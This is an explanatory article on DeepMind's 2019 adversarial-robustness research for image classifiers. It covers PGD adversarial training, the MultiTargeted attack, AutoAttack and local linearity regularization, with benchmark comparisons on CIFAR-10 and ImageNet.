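# DeepMind's 2019 work on adversarial training: local linearization, unlabeled data and the MultiTargeted attack

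## Adversarial training and its two main costs in 2019

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to resist small changes made deliberately to mislead them. At each training step, the program alters the current images in the way that most increases the classifier's error, within a fixed limit, and then adjusts the classifier to label the altered images correctly. In 2019 it was the best-performing defense of its kind, but it was slow, and the classifiers it produced did much worse on new images than on their training images.

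Researchers at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, published three papers on these problems that year. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method that required less computation. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) used unlabeled images as additional training data. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stronger attack, MultiTargeted, which the other two teams used as their hardest test.

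### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes a photograph that a network classified as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. After a change too small for people to see, at most 0.0078 per pixel, or about two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the network classified it as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

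Researchers first have to limit how much an attacker may change an image. In all three DeepMind papers, no pixel value may move up or down by more than a set amount, called the perturbation radius and written ε. A radius of 8/255 means 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker may change every value at once, raising some and lowering others.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 color images in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) divides it into 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so an attacker has 3,072 numbers to adjust. ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the benchmark version, which has more than a million training images. The photographs came from Flickr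 and search engines, and people sorted them into 1,000 classes.

Research on adversarial training describes a classifier by two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 without any defense had 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255.

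### Training against the worst case

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters to make its average loss small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class: a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause near it:

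$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and θ the network's parameters. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the trainer's. If the inner maximum were small enough for every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network. Finding the exact maximum is not feasible for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

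$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y))\big)$$

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8 and a step size α of 2, so a color value that is originally 120 can range from 112 to 128. PGD starts at a random point in that range, such as 127. It runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backward through the layers to find how a small change in each of the image's 3,072 values would affect the loss. If the slope for this value is +0.03, raising the value raises the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so it raises the value by the full step of 2, to 129, and the projection then sets it back to 128, the top of the range. With a slope of −0.03, PGD would have lowered the value to 125. At each step, PGD changes all the values at the same time, and the next step starts from the new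 image.

Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps for each training image and then updated the network once on the result. For testing they used 20 steps. They also tried training on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs much less computation because it takes a single step as large as the radius. At the larger radii, the networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD.

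### Why a robust accuracy is only as good as the attack

PGD follows the slope of the loss, so if the slope vanishes or points the wrong way, PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist, and the network looks robust when it is not. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation. It is easy to produce by, for example, replacing a network's smooth output probabilities with a hard choice of one class, which removes the slope but leaves every adversarial example in place.

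In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) distinguished the true adversarial risk, the average loss at the worst allowed input, from the risk that a particular attack measures. They named the difference "obscurity". An attack can miss the worst input but cannot go beyond it, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. They then tested published defenses with both the kind of test used in the original papers and stronger attacks.

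| Defense | Dataset and radius | Original kind of test | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | under 47% |

The denoiser is a second network that cleans each image before classification. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers had no access to the model. The people who built the denoiser had tested it with adversarial images made for the classifier alone. When Uesato and his coauthors ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, accuracy fell to zero.

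PixelDefend moves each input toward images that a generative model rates as likely. Its optimization is so long that gradients vanish during backpropagation, so the team instead attacked it with SPSA, which needs no gradients. SPSA estimates the slope from the differences in loss between pairs of randomly shifted images.

Adversarial training was the exception. The adversarially trained network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, which was a weaker attack there than PGD and found adversarial examples that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive", since an untried attack might still do better. Other work also found that few defenses held up. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed seven of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues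 still judged that few defenses had withstood attacks designed specifically against them.

### TRADES and the FGSM-20 test

The main rival to standard adversarial training in 2019 was TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It trains on clean images with the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make in the network's predictions:

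$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x),\, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta))\right]$$

The weight 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. With a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

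Those robust accuracies come from an attack that later papers call FGSM-20, which is a form of PGD despite its name. It takes 20 steps of 0.003 within a radius of 0.031, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-255 scale, that is about 0.8 per step and a radius just under 8. Other teams adopted it to compare their results with those of TRADES, but it is a weak test. Gowal and colleagues reported that combining a fixed step size, the sign rule and the cross-entropy loss had been sub-optimal on every dataset and model they had tried over the previous year.

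The choice of attack affects measured robustness even without obvious gradient masking. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47.04% under FGSM-20, 45.8% under its designers' own 20-step attack, and 44.03% under MultiTargeted. This three-point difference is small next to PixelDefend's collapse, but it matters when researchers claim a new record by two or three points.

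### The cost in computation

Each PGD step needs the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image, which takes a full forward and backward pass through the network. The steps have to run one after another because each starts where the last one ended. Ordinary training needs one such pass per update, to change the parameters. Adversarial training with K steps needs K more passes to build the perturbation, so it takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation, or about eight times as much with seven steps. Shafahi and colleagues report a ratio close to this on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step adversarial training took 5,418 minutes, nearly four days.

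On ImageNet, adversarial training required more computation than most laboratories had. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), the first paper to apply PGD training at that scale, used 53 parallel workers. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used 30 PGD steps per update and 128 high-end graphics processors. Training took 38 hours for a standard network and 52 hours for a larger one, which would have needed about nine months on a single processor.

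Taking fewer attack steps during training reduces computation, but Qin and colleagues explain that networks trained against such weak attacks often end up with masked gradients, which means they withstand weak attacks but fail against strong ones. Their own method starts from the observation that the loss around each image becomes closer to linear as the number of attack steps used in training increases.

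Shafahi and colleagues also shortened adversarial training by using each backward pass to update both the parameters and the perturbation. They trained on each batch of images several times in a row to build up the perturbation. This removed most of the extra training time on CIFAR-10. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes and gave 46.82% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.84% for seven-step adversarial training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reported that the method still took over ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, whereas ordinary training could finish in minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet.

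### The cost in generalization

The other problem, which more computing power does not solve, is that much of the resistance to attacks a network learns on its training images does not carry over to new ones. The network of Mądry and colleagues classified nearly 100% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only about 46% of test images. Without an attack it classified about 87% of test images correctly, so most of its errors under attack were caused by the attack.

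This gap is unusual because well-tuned networks of this type rarely overfit much on standard image datasets, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues point out in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). They did not find the same gap on MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, where robust accuracy was around 90% and fairly close between training and test images. Their explanation was that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, and that CIFAR-10 may be too small. If so, the remedy is more images, which are expensive when people have to label them. Uesato and colleagues set out to avoid this expense in their 2019 paper.

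### The researchers and their aims

The three papers have 13 authors in total, all at DeepMind except Dilip Krishnan of Google. Pushmeet Kohli is the only one on all three. Chongli Qin, who led the paper on linearization, and Jonathan Uesato, who led the one on unlabeled data, also coauthored Sven Gowal's paper on testing, so they helped build the attack used to test their own defenses. Po-Sen Huang, Robert Stanforth and Alhussein Fawzi also worked on two papers each.

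Most of them belonged to what DeepMind called its Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. In a post of March 28, 2019, Kohli and colleagues described the group's work in software engineering terms. They defined a bug as any behavior that departs from a system's specification, and gave resistance to small changes in the input as one possible specification. Their three lines of research were searching for inputs that violate the specification, training models to satisfy it, and proving that no violation exists. Small changes to images were a testbed, and the group also wanted to cover reinforcement learning agents, safety constraints and consistency with the laws of physics.

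On training, however, the post dealt mainly with interval bound propagation rather than the adversarial training used in the 2019 papers. Interval bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output for every allowed input, and trains the network to keep that range within the specification. The resulting guarantee does not depend on any attack. Kohli and colleagues preferred this method because searching for counterexamples often leads researchers to overestimate how well a model meets its specification. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee, and the evidence that it worked is only as strong as the attack used in the final test.

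## The MultiTargeted attack: trying every wrong class

Gowal and colleagues made the final test stronger by changing the loss that PGD maximizes. Ordinary PGD tries to change the prediction to any wrong class. MultiTargeted runs PGD separately toward each wrong class, and the attack succeeds if any of these runs changes the prediction.

### Surrogate losses

An attacker wants the classifier to pick a wrong class. The 0-1 loss measures this exactly, since it is 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise. PGD cannot maximize this loss because a tiny change to an image almost never changes the predicted class, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. Attacks therefore use a surrogate loss, a smoother function that tends to rise as the image gets closer to misclassification.

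The usual surrogates are functions of the logits, the raw scores z that a network computes for its C classes before it converts them to probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. If y is the correct class, the three losses that matter here are:

$$\text{Cross-entropy:}\quad -z_y + \log\sum_{i=1}^{C} e^{z_i}$$

$$\text{Margin loss:}\quad -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

$$\text{MultiTargeted:}\quad -z_y + z_t \quad \text{for each wrong class } t \text{ in turn}$$

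Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is an imperfect guide to whether an attack has succeeded. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.30 and each other class about 0.08. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.20. If the correct class instead has 0.45 and a single rival has 0.50, the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. For this reason Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, judge an adversarial example by the gap between the correct class and a rival.

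The margin loss measures this gap directly and is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. However, each step targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and there may be no allowed perturbation that makes the network predict that class. MultiTargeted instead keeps the same target class for a whole run.

### The algorithm and its cost

For each target class t in turn, the attack runs PGD on z_t − z_y from several random starting points. Any misclassification counts as a success, even if the network picks a class other than t.

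Gowal and colleagues replaced the sign rule with Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step for each pixel value using the gradients computed so far. The step size starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 halfway through the steps and to 0.001 after three quarters of them. They used these settings for every MultiTargeted run. For ordinary PGD, they searched over optimizers, losses and step sizes and reported the strongest version.

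The number of gradient computations per image is the number of steps, times the number of starts per class, times the number of target classes. On CIFAR-10, which has nine wrong classes per image, 1,000 steps and 20 starts per class come to 180,000 gradient computations. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so the team targeted only the few with the highest logits. For the same amount of computation, MultiTargeted with two target classes beat ordinary PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 models and on all three ImageNet models. Adding restarts did little for ordinary PGD, and even with hundreds of them it found fewer adversarial examples than MultiTargeted did with a single start per class.

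### Why separate targets help

A small example shows how the margin loss can fail. Let the input be a single number that the attacker may shift by δ, anywhere from −1 to 1. There are three classes, and class 0 is correct. The logit differences are:

$$z_1 - z_0 = -0.5 + 0.4\,\delta, \qquad z_2 - z_0 = -0.8 - \delta$$

Class 1's difference peaks at −0.1, at δ = 1, so the model never predicts class 1. It predicts class 2 whenever δ is below −0.8, and class 2's difference reaches 0.2 at δ = −1. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, which are equal at δ ≈ −0.21. If PGD starts to the left of that point, class 2 has the larger difference, the loss rises to the left, and small steps lead to δ = −1, where the attack succeeds. If PGD starts to the right, class 1 has the larger difference, and PGD climbs to δ = 1, where the prediction is still correct.

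The successful starting points cover about 39% of the range, so two random restarts succeed about 63% of the time. Cross-entropy does better here because it also includes the steeper slope of class 2. It succeeds from any start below about 0.44, so two restarts succeed about 92% of the time. MultiTargeted spends one restart on each class. The run toward class 1 fails, but the run toward class 2 moves left from every starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

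Gowal and colleagues simulated a million such problems with random linear classifiers. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, set the perturbation radius to 1, and treated the class with the highest logit before perturbation as correct. With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded in 96.16% of the cases in which an adversarial example existed. It always succeeded when the attacker could reach both wrong classes, but succeeded in only 92.39% of cases when the attacker could reach just one. Good classifiers leave few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is least reliable when testing them.

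Their theorem covers any number of classes and input dimensions. It has two conditions:

- The logits are an exactly linear function of the input throughout the allowed set of perturbed images.
- This set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A limit on the change to each pixel satisfies this condition.

MultiTargeted then finds an optimal attack within C − 1 restarts, one for each wrong class. Each logit difference is linear, and a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum below its global one, so gradient ascent reaches the maximum from any starting point. The margin loss is the largest of these differences, so its maximum is the highest of their maxima. Unlike the individual differences, though, it can have a separate local maximum for each wrong class.

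Real networks are not exactly linear, so the theorem does not guarantee success against them. Even for a linear model, either attack can be better if the allowed set is not convex, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples of both cases. They expected MultiTargeted to have an advantage in practice because adversarially trained networks tend to be almost linear close to their training images. Qin and colleagues designed their training method to reinforce this tendency.

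### Results on public models

The groups behind the standard adversarially trained networks and TRADES kept public leaderboards of attacks on their models. Gowal and colleagues compared each model's robust accuracy under their own attacks with the lowest earlier figure.

| Model | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | PGD+MT | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.51% |
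| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.44% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.42% |

PGD+MT adds the margin loss to MultiTargeted's nine losses and takes about 11% more computation. The paper's abstract attributes 44.03% and 88.36% to MultiTargeted, but both figures come from PGD+MT. The two attacks differ by two test images in 10,000 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the difference determines the ranking, because MultiTargeted alone fell one image short of the best earlier attack. Ordinary PGD beat all of these attacks after tuning.

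Gowal and colleagues traced the MNIST exception to curvature in the network's logits. They computed the gradients of the logits at 100 random points around each of ten test images. These gradients would be constant in a linear network, and they varied more in the MNIST network than in the CIFAR-10 ones. When the logits curve, even a single logit difference can have several peaks, so the number of random starts matters more than the choice of loss. MultiTargeted has to divide its starts among nine classes, which leaves fewer for each.

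Two further MNIST networks fit this account. On a small one that behaved more linearly, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for ordinary PGD with the same computation. On a larger one, MultiTargeted was the weaker attack, lowering accuracy to 92.96% compared with 91.98% for PGD. Nine times as many restarts brought MultiTargeted's figure down to 92.05%. Three networks are a small sample, but MultiTargeted's advantage was larger on the more linear ones.

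The stronger attack also changed a comparison between defenses. Xie and colleagues had added denoising layers to an ImageNet network to make it more robust. Under ordinary PGD at a radius of 16/255, the network looked more robust with these layers than without them, but under MultiTargeted the two versions were about equal. Xie and colleagues had measured the gain using attacks toward a randomly chosen class, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

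### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, not MultiTargeted, became the standard test. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They wanted a test that needed no tuning for each new defense, and they blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and on the cross-entropy loss. Gao and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked MultiTargeted because it did worse than the margin loss in some cases.

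Auto-PGD (APGD) replaces the fixed step size with one that adapts during the attack. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation radius and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

Cross-entropy fails when a network is extremely confident. Its gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, until the computer rounds it to zero. A defense can cause this just by multiplying all its logits by a large constant, which changes no prediction. On one published CIFAR-10 defense, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again. Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR)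 loss. Its targeted form is:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{a - \tfrac{1}{2}(b + c)}$$

Here a is the highest logit, b is the third-highest and c is the fourth-highest. The numerator is the same logit difference that MultiTargeted uses, and the denominator cancels any rescaling of the logits.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in a single run of 100 steps.
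- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, in 100 steps toward each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary to a target class, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 models, and more than 30 points below for eight of those. It was lower than published for every model except that of Qin and colleagues, where it was 0.03 points higher.

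On the two CIFAR-10 leaderboard models, AutoAttack gave accuracies of 44.04% and 53.08%, each within one image of the figure from Gowal and colleagues. The two procedures are quite different, so their agreement makes it less likely that either missed many adversarial examples on these models. AutoAttack also needed far less computation. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count at most 9,727 forward and backward passes per image for AutoAttack. The combined PGD+MT attack could take 400,000. On the MNIST model, AutoAttack lowered accuracy only to 88.50%, so the tuned PGD of Gowal and colleagues was the stronger attack there.

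The retest also supported the use of separate targets. Croce and Hein compared APGD run toward each of nine target classes with an untargeted version that had five restarts. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack gave the lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12 points. The exception was a defense with discontinuous outputs, which make gradients unreliable for both attacks. On MNIST the untargeted version usually did better, as in the earlier results. The targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one only five, but Gowal and colleagues had found the same advantage on CIFAR-10 with equal computation.

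AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier objections that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

### Choosing losses and targets since 2020

Later researchers have mostly tried to match or slightly improve on AutoAttack with less computation. One approach is to combine several losses in one run. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) divided 100 PGD steps among cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, with each stage starting where the last one ended. This beat PGD with any one of the losses on all 25 models they tested. On the TRADES model it lowered accuracy to 53.41%, compared with 54.21%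 for the margin loss alone, which was within 0.4 points of MultiTargeted in a single short run. Switching between the margin loss and DLR brought almost no gain because the two are so similar. *MOS-Attack* (2025) optimizes eight losses together over a set of adversarial examples, and lists multiple targeted losses among the early attempts to combine losses.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program to choose which attacks to combine. At each stage, the program added the attack that fooled the most additional images per step of computation. From 11 candidates, it selected MultiTargeted, along with the cross-entropy and DLR versions of APGD, for both ensembles it built. MultiTargeted therefore still found adversarial examples that the others missed. The ensembles beat the best known result on 29 of 45 defenses.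 The improvement was below 0.1 points for nearly every model on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points on five ImageNet models.

Gao and colleagues' attack starts with the wrong class that has the highest logit, tries only a few classes, and stops at the first success. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it took about 3% of AutoAttack's time and gave comparable results. It uses MultiTargeted's plain logit difference, which did better in their tests than six rescaled versions, including targeted DLR. This is consistent with Croce and Hein's concern about scale, because multiplying all the logits by a positive constant multiplies the slope of a plain difference by the same constant, so the sign that PGD follows stays the same.

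The wrong class with the highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. In the example above, class 1 starts closer to the correct class, with a gap of 0.5 compared with 0.8 for class 2, yet the attack can reach only class 2. MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, accounts for this by dividing each gap by the size of its gradient, which measures how fast the gap can close. This gives 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for class 1 and 0.8/1 = 0.8 for class 2, so MALT would try class 2 first. Like the theorem of Gowal and colleagues, this reasoning is exact only for linear models.

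MALT computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and targets the best nine. On ImageNet, some of its successful attacks targeted classes ranked as low as 52nd by logit, which AutoAttack never targets. Across nine CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, its robust accuracies were at most 0.07 points below AutoAttack's. The larger gain was in speed, as MALT ran about 3.5 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and about five times as fast on ImageNet.

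## Local linearization: robust training with fewer attack steps

The near-linearity that helps MultiTargeted is also the basis of a faster training method. Qin and colleagues first checked how using fewer attack steps affects adversarial training. They trained one network design on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps per update, and tested each version with MultiTargeted.

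| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 84.42% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.67% |
| 4 | 45.91% | 87.70% |
| 8 | 46.03% | 87.20% |
| 16 | 46.14% | 86.78% |

Training with one or two steps failed completely, yet going from four steps to 16 gained less than a quarter of a point. With four or more steps, the loss around the training images was nearly linear, but with one or two it was jagged, so the slope at an image predicted the nearby loss poorly. Qin and colleagues therefore penalized departures from linearity directly, using a term they named the local linearity regularizer (LLR), and expected that far fewer steps would then be enough.

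### The linearity measure and its bound

Write ℓ(x) for the loss on an image x and ∇ℓ(x) for its gradient, the list of slopes for all the pixel values. The straight-line prediction for a perturbed image is ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x), where the last term multiplies each pixel's change by its slope and adds up the results. The linearity measure γ is the largest error of this prediction within the perturbation radius:

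$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^T \nabla \ell(x)\right|$$

In the networks above, γ was on the order of 10 after training with one or two steps and on the order of 0.1 after training with four or more.

A short argument connects γ to robustness. The change in loss is the predicted change plus the prediction error:

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \delta^T\nabla \ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^T\nabla \ell(x)\big]$$

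The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, and the bracket is never larger than γ. So for every allowed δ:

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^T\nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x)$$

An attacker can therefore raise the loss a lot only if the slope is steep or the loss bends away from the line. For a single-number input with ℓ(x+δ) = 0.2 + 2δ + 15δ² and a radius of 0.1, the slope at δ = 0 is 2, so the line rises by 0.2 at δ = 0.1. The loss differs from the line by 15δ², which is largest at either end of the range, so γ is 0.15 and the bound is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. The bound is exact at δ = 0.1, where the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.55. At δ = −0.1, the linear and quadratic terms partly cancel, and the loss falls by only 0.05.

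One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Qin and colleagues called the bound trivial. Another asked why minimizing an upper bound should work better than minimizing the adversarial loss itself, as ordinary adversarial training does. The meta-reviewer praised the motivation and the extensive experiments but wrote that "No theoretical analysis is provided", which overlooks the bound and the longer proofs in the appendix. The bound is elementary, and the case for LLR rests on the experiments.

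### The training objective

LLR adds both terms of the bound to the ordinary loss on clean images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{LLR}^T \nabla \ell(x)\big|\right]$$

δ_LLR is the perturbation at which the straight-line prediction is worst, and λ and μ are weights. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues set λ to 4, μ to 3 and the weight on the clean loss to 2. In the one-number example, these weights give 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.

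For each batch of images, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the ordinary loss on the clean images.
2. Pick a random δ within the radius. The search cannot start at δ = 0, where the prediction error is zero and has no slope to follow.
3. Move δ for a fixed number of PGD steps in the direction that increases the prediction error, where ordinary adversarial training would increase the loss.
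4. Compute both penalties at the final δ, add them to the clean loss and update the network.

The last step is slow because the penalties contain the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the update has to differentiate that gradient again with respect to the network's parameters. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* that this "double backpropagation" makes training about three times as slow as one-step adversarial training. The method also needs a smooth loss, so Qin and colleagues replaced the usual ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, with softplus, a smooth version of it.

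In theory, penalizing γ alone is nearly enough. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so a steep line cannot fit it well in every direction: a line that rises steeply one way falls just as steeply the other way and soon predicts a negative loss. Qin and colleagues derived a more precise relation from a quadratic approximation of the loss:

$$|\delta^T\nabla \ell(x)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x) + |e(\delta)|\big)}$$

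Here p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and e(δ) is the error of the quadratic approximation. Because of the square root, dividing γ by 100 divides the limit on the slope by only 10, even if e(δ) is negligible.

The slope term raised robust accuracy from 49.38% to 51.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet. It also raised clean accuracy on both datasets. The third NeurIPS reviewer did not follow the logic of this term, since it limits the slope only toward δ_LLR, while the bound has to hold for every perturbation. Penalizing the overall size of the gradient would be the more obvious choice, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) does this. Adding further attacks to AutoAttack raised its success rate by only 0.08%, which suggests that the penalty does not simply hide the gradient from attacks.

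### CIFAR-10: level with TRADES

For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues retrained the competing methods using the same network and activation function. One of these methods was CURE, an earlier method that penalizes curvature. The table gives results for the larger of their two networks on all 10,000 test images.

| Method | Clean | FGSM-20 | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
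| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

Which method ranks first depends on the attack. Ordinary adversarial training leads under FGSM-20 and untargeted PGD, but it loses 5.5 points when the attack changes to MultiTargeted, and LLR moves ahead. LLR loses only 2.1 points, which Qin and colleagues took as a sign that its gradients were less misleading. But TRADES loses only 1.1 points, so this stability is not unique to LLR.

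The first reviewer doubted that the comparison with TRADES was fair. TRADES networks usually had 84% to 85% clean accuracy, but the retrained one had 88%, which suggested that its weighting favored clean accuracy over robustness. The published TRADES model supports this suspicion. It has 84.91% clean accuracy and kept 52.58% under the same MultiTargeted attack, which cuts LLR's lead from 2.28 points to 0.23. That lead is smaller than the sampling error of about half a point on 10,000 images. The two networks also differ in depth and width. The evidence supports the abstract's claim, which is only that LLR matches the best CIFAR-10 results.

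In these CIFAR-10 results, LLR used 10 attack steps per update for the smaller network and 15 for the larger one, more than the seven that Mądry and colleagues had used. In a separate experiment without the slope term, two-step LLR reached 44.50% robust accuracy, while two-step adversarial training got 0%. One-step LLR reached 93.03% clean accuracy but only 1.6% robust accuracy.

### ImageNet: the speed claim

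On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, LLR needed only two steps per update. Qin and colleagues compared it with their own versions of both adversarial training and Xie and colleagues' denoising network, each trained with 30 steps.

| Method | Steps | Clean | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Denoising network | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |

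The evaluation used only the first 1,000 images, which gives each robust accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 7.3-point lead is too large to be explained by sampling error. The omission of MultiTargeted is a more serious limit. Looping over 1,000 classes would have taken days on 50 graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained models more than that of LLR models, so it might have widened the gap here too, but nobody measured this.

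On 128 of Google's TPU cores, training took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training, a roughly fivefold speedup. This is smaller than the fifteenfold cut in steps, partly because of double backpropagation. The speedup also depends on the baseline's use of 30 steps. In the CIFAR-10 experiment that motivated LLR, four steps had been nearly as good as 16. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, likewise found no significant benefit from using more than about seven to ten steps on CIFAR-10. If training time grows with the number of steps plus one, seven-step adversarial training on ImageNet would have taken about nine hours. Qin and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so LLR may be only slightly faster than adversarial training with a sensible number of steps.

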